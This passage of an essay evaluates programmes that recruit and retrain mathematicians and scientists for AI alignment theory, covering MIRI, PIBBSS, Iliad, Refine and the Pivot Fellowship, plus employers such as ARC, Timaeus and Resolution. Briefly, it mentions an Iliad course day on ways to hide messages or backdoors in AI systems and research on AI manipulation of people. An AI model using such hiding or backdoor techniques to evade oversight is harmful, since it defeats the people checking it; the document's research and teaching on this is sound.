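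To make up for this, MIRI spent heavily on meeting people. The workshops for computer scientists lasted four or five days and cost participants nothing, not even travel. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* says that they drew largely on groups such as functional programmers, who use languages like Haskell. For 2018, MIRI reported these results:

| Route in 2018 | Mainly for | People | Result |
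|---|---|---|---|
| Eight workshops for computer scientists | Engineers | About 120, at 15 per workshop | 1 full-time hire, 4 interns, about 10 good prospects |
| Summer fellows programme | Mathematicians | 30 | New write-ups and collaborations |
| Internships | Both | 9, for about 2.5 months each | 3 whom MIRI wanted to hire, 2 of them with formal offers |
| Retraining grants | Programmers | 2 | 1 became a research scientist elsewhere |

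The rows overlap because some interns had come through the workshops. The figure of one full-time hire from about 120 people understates the return, since it leaves out the prospects who joined later and the several other participants who went to other safety organisations. By the end of 2019, most of MIRI's hires and job trials came from these workshops.

Mathematicians remained interested in MIRI while it was recruiting engineers. According to MIRI, its summer fellows programme had more than 170 applicants for 30 places in 2018, up from 50 for 20 places the year before. The programme had also become more mathematical.

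### Paying programmers to retrain

The retraining grants came from a separate $150,000 that Open Philanthropy gave MIRI in June 2018. Open Philanthropy said the project would provide stipends and guidance to promising computer programmers and other technically skilled people, so they could leave their jobs for three to six months to prepare for work on AI safety. MIRI took no formal applications. Buck Shlegeris, a software engineer on its staff who helped with recruiting, chose the candidates.

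By the end of the year MIRI had made two grants and spent $54,000, or $27,000 a person. At that rate the full sum would have supported five or six people. One recipient, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at Partnership on AI, a non-profit. He may well have moved into the field without the stipend, and two people are too few to tell how well such grants work. The scheme also provides very little evidence about retraining mathematicians, because it wasn't mainly meant for them.

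### Eight more research staff

In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it had eight more research staff than two years earlier. A ninth would start in February and bring the team to 20, counting one person on a six-month trial. This was close to its goal of adding about ten. Spending had tripled from about $2 million in 2017 to about $6 million in 2019, while the research team hadn't quite doubled. Some of the money went on a larger office and on raising salaries that had been well below market rates.

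Engineers were harder to find than MIRI expected. In November 2018, Buck Shlegeris said that MIRI would take dozens if it could, but would probably hire about ten over the next year. He later said the actual number was around five. He had come to think MIRI needed to be pickier about technical ability, because small differences in skill made a large difference to output in such abstract work. The team's Haskell code made good programmers faster but was difficult for anyone slow to learn its abstractions. MIRI also preferred to try people out as interns before hiring them, which caused further delay.

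His other reason was management. MIRI's engineers had to decide for themselves what to work on, so each needed to understand the whole project. Shlegeris thought that with more managers, MIRI could plausibly have hired engineers who were very good in other ways. MIRI had relaxed its demand for research taste but had in effect replaced it with a demand for self-direction and a taste for abstraction, so the software industry's huge supply of engineers was little help.

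Shlegeris suggested that it might even be worth taking a Haskell job in the hope of joining MIRI later, but he was uneasy about giving this advice because it meant preparing for a single employer. An engineer who had trained for MIRI's projects depended on MIRI continuing them, whereas one who trains for experiments on language models can apply to many teams.

### The new directions fail

At the start of 2020, MIRI planned to run ten more workshops that year and add around ten more research staff by the end of 2021. Soares admitted that progress had been slower than he expected but thought the work was on a productive track.

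A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the new directions had largely failed, and that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that the work was too slow for the time he thought was left before very powerful AI. Some staff left because MIRI was dropping the research that suited them, while others tried to rescue it or moved to new lines of research.

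A shortage of staff probably wasn't the main reason. MIRI had come close to its hiring goal, and Soares didn't list a lack of engineers among the possible causes. But several of the new people had been there for only about a year, so the enlarged team had little time to show what it could do. Poor execution could also mean that MIRI had hired the wrong people or managed them badly. Outsiders can't tell, because most of the work remained private.

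The failure is also weak evidence about mathematicians, since Garrabrant's agent foundations team had a separate programme. At the start of 2018 Garrabrant predicted the team's progress in five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited and 3 meant modest. At the end of the year he scored its progress lower than he had predicted in three areas and the same in two. MIRI warned against reading much into this, because he graded only published work and more of the research stayed private than he had expected.

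Duncan Sabien, a member of staff at MIRI, later gave his personal view that the agent foundations team was a clear success, whose ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He thought the large engineering project had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. His view of his own employer isn't independent evidence, but if he is right, the people who were hardest to recruit did the more useful work.

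### The end of the theory team

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI did not try to expand the agent foundations team. It often told researchers and engineers who didn't fit its unusual needs to apply to Redwood Research, an experimental group. MIRI (2024) announced in its January strategy update that it would probably prioritize policy and public communication over research. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed in an added note, saying that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. She wanted more experimental staff, as well as theoretical work that drew on the agent foundations team's experience.

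The team left at the end of June. MIRI (2024) praised its work and explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored it, had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time. The leadership considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group that used MIRI's legal and financial structure, but decided against both.

Lack of money doesn't explain the decision. That December, MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. In 2025 it spent about $7.1 million, nearly as much as in 2020, when its team was at its largest. By then it had one team for communications and another for governance, and supported only a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). Duleba (2026), a former member of staff, likewise writes in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that the technical research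 never stopped but became a much smaller part of what MIRI does.

In 2015 MIRI lacked suitable mathematicians, and in 2019 it lacked engineers who could manage themselves. By 2024 it had enough money and theorists, but it had stopped offering posts because its leaders no longer expected the research to succeed in time. A recruitment programme could not have changed that.

It is unclear whether the leaders were right. A commenter on the January update pointed out that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the core problem, and that many of them shared background assumptions. Their failure would therefore be weak evidence of what a larger and more varied group could do. MIRI's recruiting may have contributed to this similarity, because for years it selected people whose research taste closely matched its own.

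The theorists' prospects depended heavily on MIRI. Abram Demski attended the 2016 workshop and became one of MIRI's most prolific writers on decision theory. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), he wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant. Evan Hubinger, who joined MIRI in 2019 from a software background and published work on how training can go wrong, has done much better, and Anthropic lists him as the leader of its Alignment Stress-Testing team.

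## Fellowships that retrain mathematicians, physicists and other scientists

MIRI spent years looking for people who already thought about alignment much as it did. Several newer programmes recruit researchers from other sciences to try alignment work for a few months, usually alongside someone already in the field. Such programmes could quickly increase the supply of theorists if the main shortage is of people with mathematical or scientific skill, but a few months may be too short if the shortage is of people who can judge which problems matter.

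Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) has run fellowships of this kind since 2022. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship has kept the PIBBSS name. The founders bet that people who study brains, ecosystems or economies know useful things about intelligent behaviour that machine-learning researchers don't.

### PIBBSS in 2022

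In its first year PIBBSS took 20 fellows for 12 weeks and matched them with 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology and two from economics. There was also a chemist and a computational social scientist. Fellows received $3,000 a month, attended two retreats and could work from a shared office in Prague. A six-week reading group introduced them to AI risk before the fellowship began.

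The organisers judged that at least 6–10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on a promising line of research. The projects they liked included one on how brains shape their own rewards and another on how well people could resist manipulation by future AI systems. They also believed the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk.

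The second figure is more believable than a similar claim about MATS would be, because an evolutionary biologist who has never read about alignment probably wasn't about to start working on it. But the difference could be anything from a new research topic to a new career. The organisers had worried that people from such different fields would be less likely to commit to alignment, and they thought it was too early to tell.

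The fellows had produced little written work by the end of the summer. The organisers suspected that this was partly because of their academic careers, since fellows tended to aim for papers rather than forum posts. Papers take longer, so other researchers had to wait longer to read and criticise the fellows' ideas.

The fellowship also taught too little machine learning. Suppose a biologist wants to predict what goals a trained model will have. She knows that natural selection favoured animals with many offspring, yet the animals ended up wanting food, warmth and company. To judge whether training could have a similar result, she needs to know what training rewards and what it changes inside the model. The organisers found that projects like this needed the most new concepts, and that they hadn't taught fellows enough machine learning to develop them. For later projects on current methods,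 they planned to give more weight to previous machine-learning experience. A background in another science therefore replaces less machine-learning training than one might hope, at least for work on today's models.

Ten of the fellowship's 14 mentors answered a survey. Eight thought it was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six of those thought it was better. Even if the four who didn't answer had all disagreed, the eight would still be a majority. This matters because a shortage of supervision often limits hiring, and a mentor who gains a useful collaborator loses less research time than one who only teaches.

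### More experienced fellows in 2023

Fellows with little research experience struggled in 2022. Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran the programme in 2023, accepted 18 people who had, on average, about three more years of research experience than the 2022 fellows. Most were postdocs or near the end of a doctorate.

The organisers also changed the programme so that fellows spent the second half of the summer together in Prague, wrote three reports on their plans and progress, and presented their work at a public symposium, which drew about 170 visitors. The organisers were considerably happier with the research this time. They gave the reports part of the credit, but the fellows were also more experienced, so it's hard to know how much the new structure helped.

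The projects varied widely. Martín Soto looked for a decision-making method that would satisfy a list of desirable properties, and worked out which of those properties conflict. Matthew Lutz, who had studied army ants, investigated whether groups of language models develop abilities that a single model lacks. Gabriel Weil wrote about using liability law to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. His work is useful, but it doesn't add a researcher to technical alignment.

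Guillaume Corlouer tested a prediction of singular learning theory on models small enough to simulate their training exactly. The theory describes an ideal learner that weighs all possible parameter settings, whereas ordinary training moves through them one step at a time. Corlouer found that training matched the theory when it moved from an ordinary region into a singular one, where many settings give the same behaviour, but seemed to depart from it when training got stuck in a singular region.

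One fellow reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience don't carry over directly to interpretability, and that some may be of no use there. Mathematical skills may transfer more easily. One mentor said a fellow had proved a theorem about when an agent's way of making decisions would survive the agent's own scrutiny. According to the theorem, a weak version of surviving this scrutiny is equivalent to dynamic consistency, which roughly means sticking to one's earlier plans.

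A handful of fellows worked without a mentor, and the organisers thought this went well. They allowed it only when they were excited by the proposal and had good evidence that the person could work independently. Experienced scientists who work this way can ease the pressure on supervisors, though probably only if they arrive with a good question.

Nora and Dusan believed that the programme had led more fellows to move into AI risk research than it had in 2022, but they gave no number. Some of the moves they listed were to research positions at PIBBSS itself. Those positions may be good, but PIBBSS is not an independent judge of the training it gave the fellows it took on.

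### A mathematician and a biomedical researcher in 2024

The third fellowship moved to London for the full three months. PIBBSS lists 12 projects, one of them background research by a journalist. The fellows were again more senior than the year before, and more of them worked on current models. By a rough count, six of the 12 projects were about language models or their internal activity, compared with at least five of 18 in the previous fellowship. The organisers welcomed the closer contact with current systems but wanted a better balance in future, because the programme's strength was supposed to be its wide range of research.

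Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on the mathematics of singular learning theory. The theory compares explanations of the same data using a quantity called free energy, which is lower for better explanations. After *n* data points, a formula due to the statistician Sumio Watanabe gives approximately:

free energy ≈ *nL* + λ log *n* − (*m* − 1) log log *n* + *c*

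*L* is the average error at the best parameter settings. λ measures the model's effective complexity there, *m* is a whole number that also depends on the shape of the set of best settings, and *c* collects the terms that don't grow with *n*. An ordinary model with two parameters has λ = 1 and *m* = 1, so at *n* = 1,000 the two middle terms come to about 6.9. If a model's predictions depend only on the product of its two parameters, and the right product is zero, then any setting with either parameter at zero is equally good. This gives λ = ½ and *m* = 2, and the same terms come to only about 1.5. A constant of one or two is then about as large as those two terms together, so leaving it out could change which explanation is preferred.

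Liokumovich derived some of these missing terms. He also extended the Jeffreys prior, a standard way of weighting parameter settings before seeing any data, to singular models. In an ordinary model, this weighting makes the constant the same everywhere. The usual definition fails for singular models because it gives no weight to the settings that the theory is about.

His case fits what one would expect of an established mathematician. Other people had already set the problem, and any expert could see what an answer would look like. He could also keep his university post. He planned to keep working with researchers in the area and might supervise doctoral students in AI safety, which would add places for newcomers without an alignment organisation having to hire him. PIBBSS considers his move a significant counterfactual effect because it might not have happened otherwise, which is plausible,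 although "might not" covers a wide range of probabilities.

Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into readable parts called features. If two features are independent and each is active on 1% of words, both will be active on about one word in 10,000. Clarke found that features are not independent, and that some appear together far more often than others. Someone who reads them one at a time may therefore miss what a group of them represents. This is experimental work that a biomedical researcher can retrain to do without inventing a new theory of agents.

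The third case, Agustín Martínez Suñé's, is less clear. He combined language models with automated planning software to get measurable safety guarantees for AI agents. PIBBSS attributes his postdoc offer from a leading university directly to the fellowship, but calls the offer informal in its list of projects. He had also begun setting up an AI safety scholarship programme for Argentina.

PIBBSS chose these three for a list of six highlights, so the other fellows may have gained less. The mentors' ratings are a broader measure, and six of the eight mentors who gave one rated the outcome at least seven out of ten. One mentor put a fellow's interpretability paper at the 70th percentile, which is good for a newcomer but fairly modest for a programme that hopes other sciences will supply insights the field has missed.

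PIBBSS (2026) announced its first winter fellowship, for about 20 people in Cape Town from November 2026. It also said that over 73 alumni had gone on to roles in government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research. The first three years had about 50 fellows, so that figure must include later groups. It isn't a placement rate, because it includes academia, where most of the fellows started.

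### Iliad's courses for mathematicians

Iliad, the organisation behind the ILIAD conference, aims more narrowly at mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. Its present programmes grew out of a six-week residency it ran with PIBBSS in London in January and February 2026. According to PIBBSS's call for applicants (2025), residents would typically be doctoral or postdoctoral researchers and would receive $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. They would each spend the six weeks writing a research proposal with a mentor, and Iliad would then help them apply for another 6 to 24 months of funding.

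The call listed 35 possible topics and starred the 20 that were already fairly well developed. Most of the starred topics concerned how models learn or what happens inside them. Rational preferences, embedded agency, and how an agent could safely design its successor were not starred, so residents who chose them would have had to do more to define their own projects. Newcomers to agent foundations again get the least help, even though the people running this programme want more work in that area.

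After the pilot, Iliad split the residency in two. The Intensive is a taught course that normally lasts four weeks, and the Fellowship is about three months of research with a mentor. Someone who does very well in the Intensive has a better chance of getting into the Fellowship. Iliad can watch people work for a month this way, and should learn more about them than it could from an application.

The Intensive covers roughly one topic a day, with about six and a half hours of teaching and exercises. Iliad has published the materials from the first course, held in April 2026, which about 20 people helped to write. They fall into five groups:

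- what alignment is, how AI companies attempt it, and how a model can learn what people want from their choices
- theories of how neural networks learn, including singular learning theory
- interpretability and the study of abstractions, with one day on machine-learning engineering
- agents, including reinforcement learning, decision theory and agent foundations
- safety guarantees and their limits, such as proofs about debate and ways to hide messages or backdoors

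Participants prove results as well as read about them. On the day about debate, for instance, they prove that a weak judge listening to two powerful debaters can in principle settle any problem that a computer could solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it took. They then look at why this might fail with real debaters, who can produce arguments with a flaw that neither side can find.

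The published course notes described an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, but poorer. The notes concluded that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it had a utility function, a score for each outcome, which it tries to maximise. A commenter objected to this conclusion, which assumes that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. An agent that has no ranking for some pairs can also avoid the losses, for example by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

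Another commenter accepted the objection but pointed out that many real tasks rank every outcome, such as those where more profit is always better. Mathematicians are well placed to spot the gap in the original argument, but mathematical ability is a weak predictor of how well someone will judge whether future AI systems will rank every outcome.

*Announcing*, Iliad's notice of programmes for the second half of 2026, nevertheless says that Iliad would choose people on their "estimated mathematical strength". The standard for the first course wasn't especially high. Sixteen of the 40 applicants took part, an acceptance rate of 40%, compared with under 6% for MATS. An organiser told one prospective applicant, who had taken undergraduate calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that this would probably have been enough in April, though the standard might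 rise. The Fellowship is much harder to get into without mathematical research experience or a strong performance in the Intensive.

Iliad has expanded quickly. It scheduled six Intensives for 2026, in April, June, August, September, October and November. The April Intensive took 16 people, and the organisers thought they might soon reach 30. If each Intensive took between 16 and 30 people, the six would teach roughly 100 to 180 in total, more than all the alignment theorists working in 2025, even by the most generous count. Intensive participants get $5,000 towards travel and housing, and fellows in the autumn programme got $6,000 a month.

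Iliad also added three Fellowship groups, starting in October, November and December, to the one that began in September. They last 11 to 14 weeks. Iliad (2026) explained that little time may remain before very powerful AI and that it had enough good applicants. MIRI's leaders also thought time was short, but they concluded that it was too late for this kind of theory, while Iliad concluded that it should train people faster.

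The September fellows finished on 4 December 2026, the October group is due to finish later that month, and the last two groups run into 2027, so it is too early to know how many will stay. Iliad reported that participants in the April course generally liked it and would recommend it. It also admitted that the teaching was uneven and that not everyone was convinced by the choice of topics.

The materials may reach more people than the course does. Dovetail includes them on its fellows' reading list, and Fields Academy, which runs shared graduate courses in Toronto, suggests them as reading for a 12-week course called Mathematics for AI Safety. Doctoral students can take a course like that to find out whether the subject interests them without leaving their degree or moving to another city. Reaching each student costs very little, though few will change field as a result.

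### Refine and the search for new agendas

In most of these programmes, newcomers work with a mentor on a question the mentor already understands. In 2022 Adam Shimi, a researcher at the London AI company Conjecture, ran a more ambitious programme called Refine. It aimed to produce independent researchers with radically new agendas of their own, as Wentworth, Christiano and Kosoy have.

Shimi thought that mistaken ideas about entry requirements put people off. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* argued that much good conceptual work needs only basic mathematics and philosophy, and that people can pick up the relevant machine learning as they go. This is almost the opposite of Wentworth's view that newcomers need a physics postdoc's level of skill. Refine looked above all for persistence, resourcefulness and unusual ways of thinking.

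Five people took part for about three months and received housing and roughly $3,000 a month after tax. They were to spend the first month studying the alignment problem and the assumptions behind existing approaches. In the remaining two, they would come up with ideas, test them and discard the bad ones, until each had one that deserved another six months of funding.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the programme zero out of five against its own target. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from established ones. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

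Five people are too few to show that the approach can't work. If each participant had a one in ten chance of founding a new agenda, all five would fail 59% of the time, compared with 3% if the chance were one in two. The result is therefore evidence against a very high success rate but gives little evidence about a low one, which might still be worth funding if a new agenda is valuable enough.

Shimi also thought he could have run the programme better. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he had no real chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. Every participant still needed to improve in at least one trait he considered essential, such as generating ideas or coping with the strain of independent work. He came to think the programme should have begun with more exercises and a broad survey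 of existing research.

Shimi also reported that the participants published about 25 posts, and that several alignment researchers said the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. All five participants said the programme had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. But some were already working in alignment when they came, and Shimi noted that other researchers' comments were negative.

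One reader considered his target too harsh, because even a very good programme would mostly produce variations on existing approaches. The same reader thought three months was clearly too short, but that anyone running a much longer programme would need to be confident that it didn't hold the participants back. Another reader suggested asking established researchers whether the participants were on their way to something promising. That would have been a fairer test after three months, though it relies on the judgement of people whose agendas the participants were supposed to depart from.

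Shimi didn't run Refine again. MATS and PIBBSS had started to fill part of the gap, and he had come to doubt Refine's aim. He thought that training people to find new agendas leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation, and he preferred to work on it himself. This was a sensible choice if he was right about his own abilities, but it also shows how easily a programme for theorists can lose the one person able to run it.

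More recently, AFFINE has held an intensive retreat on the fundamental difficulties of alignment, where participants mostly taught one another. Its organisers published their retrospective as a story to convey the spirit of the event, so it gives a better picture of the days than of what they achieved.

### A full year to change field

Retraining for only a few months is unusual elsewhere in science. The Simons Foundation, an American charity that funds mathematics and basic research, started its Pivot Fellowship in 2022 for established academics who want to change subject. The first seven fellows were all assistant professors or above. Each spent a year learning a new field from a mentor, with salary support and money for research and travel. They could then apply for up to $1.5 million over three years to continue in that field.

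The foundation gave the mentor $50,000 for research as an incentive to supervise, more than five times the $9,000 that a PIBBSS fellow received as a full stipend in 2022. Alignment has few senior people and many applicants for their time. A payment like this might help if mentors could use it to hire an assistant, but it wouldn't create more mentors in the short run.

Fellows often moved far from their original fields. Albion Lawrence went from theoretical high-energy physics to studying ocean turbulence, and J. Xavier Prochaska went from studying distant galaxies to predicting harmful algal blooms. Later fellows had results by the fellowship's annual meeting in April 2026, according to the Simons Foundation (2026). Axel Saenz Rodriguez, who had worked in pure mathematics, derived a formula for how a magnetic field changes the frequency of certain waves in a two-dimensional material. His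 physicist mentors could explain why the question mattered, and experiments can test the formula.

Another fellow, Nicole Rust, had a problem more like those in alignment theory. She moved from vision and memory to the study of mood, which scientists don't understand well enough to measure reliably and can't understand well without measuring. Rust started with an imperfect measure, asking people how they felt while they played a gambling game. She built a model of how wins and losses changed their answers, used it to estimate the mood of monkeys playing the same game, and then found neurons whose activity followed the estimates. People who study what a language model "believes" or "wants" can also start with rough measures and improve them, but theorists who study systems that don't exist yet have nothing to measure.

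A year also gives fellows time to find out that their first idea was wrong, and most Pivot fellows have a university post to return to. But the fellowship suits people who already know how to run a research programme, and it would be an expensive way to find out whether a 26-year-old physicist likes alignment. The foundation's account of the meeting describes talks by eight fellows, and other fellows attended but gave no talks. Like PIBBSS's highlights, the account shows that some people can change field successfully but doesn't give the proportion who do.

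### What the programmes report

The table covers one Iliad course and one Iliad Fellowship, since the others have reported even less.

| Programme | Length | Intake | Participants' prior level | Reported success | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS 2022 | 12 weeks | 20 | Mostly graduate-level researchers | 6–10 made interesting progress; significant effect on 12 | Organisers |
| PIBBSS 2023 | 3 months | 18 | Mostly late doctoral students and postdocs | Better research and more moves into the field than in 2022, with no count | Organisers |
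| PIBBSS 2024 | 3 months | 12 projects | Typically doctorate or above | 6 of 8 mentors gave the outcome 7/10 or more | Mentors |
| PIBBSS and Iliad residency, 2026 | 6 weeks | No figure | Doctoral students and postdocs | No figure | Nobody yet |
| Iliad Intensive, April 2026 | 4 weeks | 16 | Strong mathematics, in some cases undergraduate | Most participants liked it | Participants |
| Iliad Fellowship, autumn 2026 | 3 months | No figure | Mathematical research experience or a strong Intensive | No figure | Nobody yet |
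| Refine 2022 | 3 months | 5 | Mixed; some already in alignment | 0 of 5 had a radically new agenda; all 5 found it more useful than their alternative | Organiser; participants |
| Pivot 2022 | 1 year | 7 | Professors | No figure | Nobody yet |

The rows measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the programmes. Refine looks worst partly because Shimi set a demanding target in advance and judged the results against it. If he had asked only whether participants made interesting progress, he might have reported three or four out of five. PIBBSS might have scored close to zero if it had counted only radically new agendas.

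None of these figures measures a counterfactual effect either, because nobody can observe what the participants would have done without the programme. When Refine's participants said the programme was more useful than their alternative, they had to imagine the alternative, and they were answering someone they had just spent three months with. They may well have been right, but they would probably have given similar answers if the true effect had been small.

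A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose 12 of 20 fellows are working on alignment two years later. If none of them would have done so otherwise, the programme added 12 people. But they were all interested enough to give up a summer, and if nine of them would have found another way in, perhaps through MATS or by writing to a researcher, the programme added three. In both cases the organisers would see the same 12 people and could truthfully describe how much each had learned.

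The error is probably smallest for people like the 2022 PIBBSS fellows who had never heard of alignment, and largest for those at Refine who already worked in it. Iliad's applicants probably fall in between, because a mathematician who finds a course on alignment theory has usually been reading about the subject already.

A comparison group would show what similar people do without a fellowship, which otherwise has to be imagined. The simplest fair method is to draw lots among applicants who are about equally good and follow everyone up two years later. But the groups would need to be large. If 60% of 20 fellows and 40% of 20 similar people without a place went on to work in alignment, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −10 to +50 percentage points. A study would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. PIBBSS would have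 to combine about five years of fellows to reach that number, while Iliad, which runs six courses a year and has a growing number of applicants, could recruit enough people in a year or two.

Even a good lottery would measure only a programme's effect on the people who won places. Suppose one winner later gets the only vacant post at a small theory group, and an applicant who lost the lottery, and would otherwise have got that post, takes a job in finance. The study would count one success for the programme, but the theory group would be no larger than it would have been without the programme.

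## Where theorists find work in alignment

Small theory groups rarely have several vacancies at once. ARC had two research staff when it advertised for more in early 2022, and McAleese counted four in 2025. In January 2024 ARC paused hiring, expecting to resume in the second half of the year. It takes visiting researchers for about ten weeks at a time, and most of its staff first came as visitors. It has offered salaries of $150,000 to $400,000, so pay is probably not what keeps mathematicians away.

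At CORAL and Dovetail, too, theorists usually start in a temporary position. Kosoy offered to mentor fellows in the 2026 PIBBSS programme, typically doctoral students or postdocs who had already proved original theorems. Each fellow would choose a project from her list, often to work out rigorously an idea that existed only in outline. She might then offer the best fellows a paid fellowship at CORAL, if she had the money.

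### Why ARC needs mathematicians

ARC wants to use a network's weights to calculate how often it will fail. Suppose a harmful output appears only when 30 signals inside a network are all on, and each is on half the time. If the signals are independent, the chance of that output is (1/2)³⁰, or about one in a billion. A million test runs would almost certainly miss it, but anyone who knows the structure can calculate its probability by multiplying.

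If the signals instead come in 15 pairs, and the two signals in a pair always agree, the chance becomes (1/2)¹⁵, or about one in 33,000. Multiplying all 30 probabilities then gives an answer that is far too low. A better method has to keep track of which signals move together. But 30 signals form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and a layer of a real network has thousands of signals, so no method could track every combination. The mathematical problem is to find out which combinations a method can ignore and how wrong its answer might then be.

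ARC is looking for methods that work across network designs. This takes a general argument, because experiments can only show that a shortcut works on the networks tested. According to MATS, most of the projects ARC offers fellows are theoretical, though some involve implementing a proposed algorithm and testing how well it performs.

Some of ARC's researchers trained in areas of mathematics that have little to do with neural networks. Jacob Hilton has a doctorate in set theory, and MATS lists George Robinson, who studied algebraic number theory at Oxford. ARC evidently values general mathematical ability.

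### Timaeus and Simplex

Timaeus has two main research programmes, which it calls spectroscopy and patterning. Spectroscopy borrows an idea from physics. To learn about a magnet, a physicist can apply a weak magnetic field and measure how much the magnetisation changes, which gives the magnet's susceptibility. Timaeus similarly studies how part of a neural network would respond to a small change in the training data.

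Retraining the network for every possible change would cost far too much, but there is a shortcut. Let φ be a number that describes what one part of the network does. Let Δ*L* be the rise in a parameter setting's average error when the data include slightly more of one kind of text, such as legal documents. For an ideal learner that weighs all parameter settings by how well they fit the data, adding legal text changes the average of φ at a rate proportional to:

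−Cov(φ, Δ*L*)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. To estimate it, researchers can sample many settings close to those of the trained network and measure how φ and Δ*L* vary together. If four equally likely settings have φ = 1, 2, 3 and 4 and Δ*L* = 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the covariance is −0.125. Settings with a higher φ do better on legal text, so adding legal text raises φ.

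Patterning reverses the calculation, starting from a desired change in the network and working out which data would produce it. Suppose adding a unit of computer code raises part A by 2 and part B by 1, while adding a unit of legal text raises each by 1. To raise A by 1 and leave B unchanged, a researcher would add a unit of code and remove a unit of legal text.

Both calculations can fail without an engineer necessarily noticing. The formula holds only for small changes, and a sampler can miss whole regions of a space with billions of dimensions. In singular models, the best settings can also form shapes that cross themselves or have sharp points, where the usual statistical approximations fail. Algebraic geometers study shapes like these, and Timaeus employs some of them alongside people from statistical physics and Bayesian statistics.

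In April 2026 Timaeus was looking for three research scientists and one engineer. Theorists needed a graduate degree, preferably a doctorate, in mathematics, mathematical physics or theoretical computer science, and had to be comfortable proving theorems. Programming skill was helpful but not required, and applicants didn't need to know singular learning theory in depth. Timaeus offered $80,000 to $200,000. *Research scientist and research engineer roles*, its notice for a January round, had offered hourly contracts equivalent to salaries of $80,000 to $160,000. The higher maximum in April came from a 25% bonus for working at one of its three hubs.

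A research scientist job doesn't necessarily involve theoretical work. In Timaeus' January advert, *Research Scientist*, the first duty listed was running experiments on language models. In April, Timaeus gave theorist as one of three profiles for the three posts, but expected many of the best applicants not to fit any profile neatly. A mathematician who could also program would therefore have had a better chance than one who only proved theorems.

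A theoretical physicist and a neuroscientist founded Simplex, which also combines mathematics with experiments. It studies how networks represent uncertainty about the process that produces their data. For example, a machine might be permanently in state A, where it prints "heads" 90% of the time, or permanently in state B, where it prints "heads" 50% of the time. An observer who starts out thinking the states equally likely and sees one "heads" should put the probability of A at 0.45/0.70, or about 64%. A network that predicts the machine's output well has to keep track of something like this number. For more complicated machines, a theorist can calculate in advance the pattern that the possible beliefs form, and an experimenter can look for it inside a trained network.

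### A large new employer

In June 2026, researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus formed a non-profit called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution, because a start-up was already called Sequent, and opened a hiring round, according to its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

Resolution argues that AI companies' experiments are unlikely to justify confidence in a superintelligent system before it is trained. So it is pursuing several theoretical and experimental approaches at once, accepting that all of them may fail. Irving thinks theory has had too little attention because AI companies have kept succeeding by trial and error. Reed, who interviewed him, says that proving a family of methods can't work would also be useful, because companies could stop spending money on it.

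Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given Resolution a grant of up to $160 million, four times what the funder planned to spend on all 21 research areas in its 2025 call. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. If half of the certain money went on staff at $400,000 a year each, it would pay for 27 people for five years. Those assumptions are invented, and many of the staff will do experiments, but few theory groups have ever been able to plan on that scale.

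The condition on hiring also suggests that Resolution is no longer limited by money. The funder is willing to pay for more people if Resolution can find them.

Resolution has since added an agent foundations team, two years after MIRI parted ways with its own. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the members described their reservations about joining. They worried that automating research could speed up AI in general, and wrote that joining didn't mean they endorsed everything else the organisation does. Some theorists may turn down well-paid posts because of the same reservations.

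RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is another new employer for people with mathematical training. Its founders include cryptographers, who have experience turning vague aims into definitions. For example, cryptographers can define a message as secret if no opponent with realistic computing power can tell its encrypted form from that of another message of the same length. They can then prove that a particular system meets this definition. RESI hopes to do the same for the safety of advanced AI, and to prove which guarantees are impossible.

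### Theorists and philosophers at AI companies

AI companies also employ theorists, though usually within teams that do experiments. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists Google DeepMind's work on causal models of agents and a new form of debate between AI systems, which Jonah Brown-Cohen of DeepMind developed with Irving. It also names Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at OpenAI, but nearly all the OpenAI work it lists is experimental.

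OpenAI seems to prefer paying for theory done elsewhere. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it argues that its own advantage lies in work that needs its most capable models and a lot of computing. It thinks outsiders can do conceptual and theoretical research just as well. This division of labour is sensible, but it means even a company that values theory may advertise few jobs for theorists.

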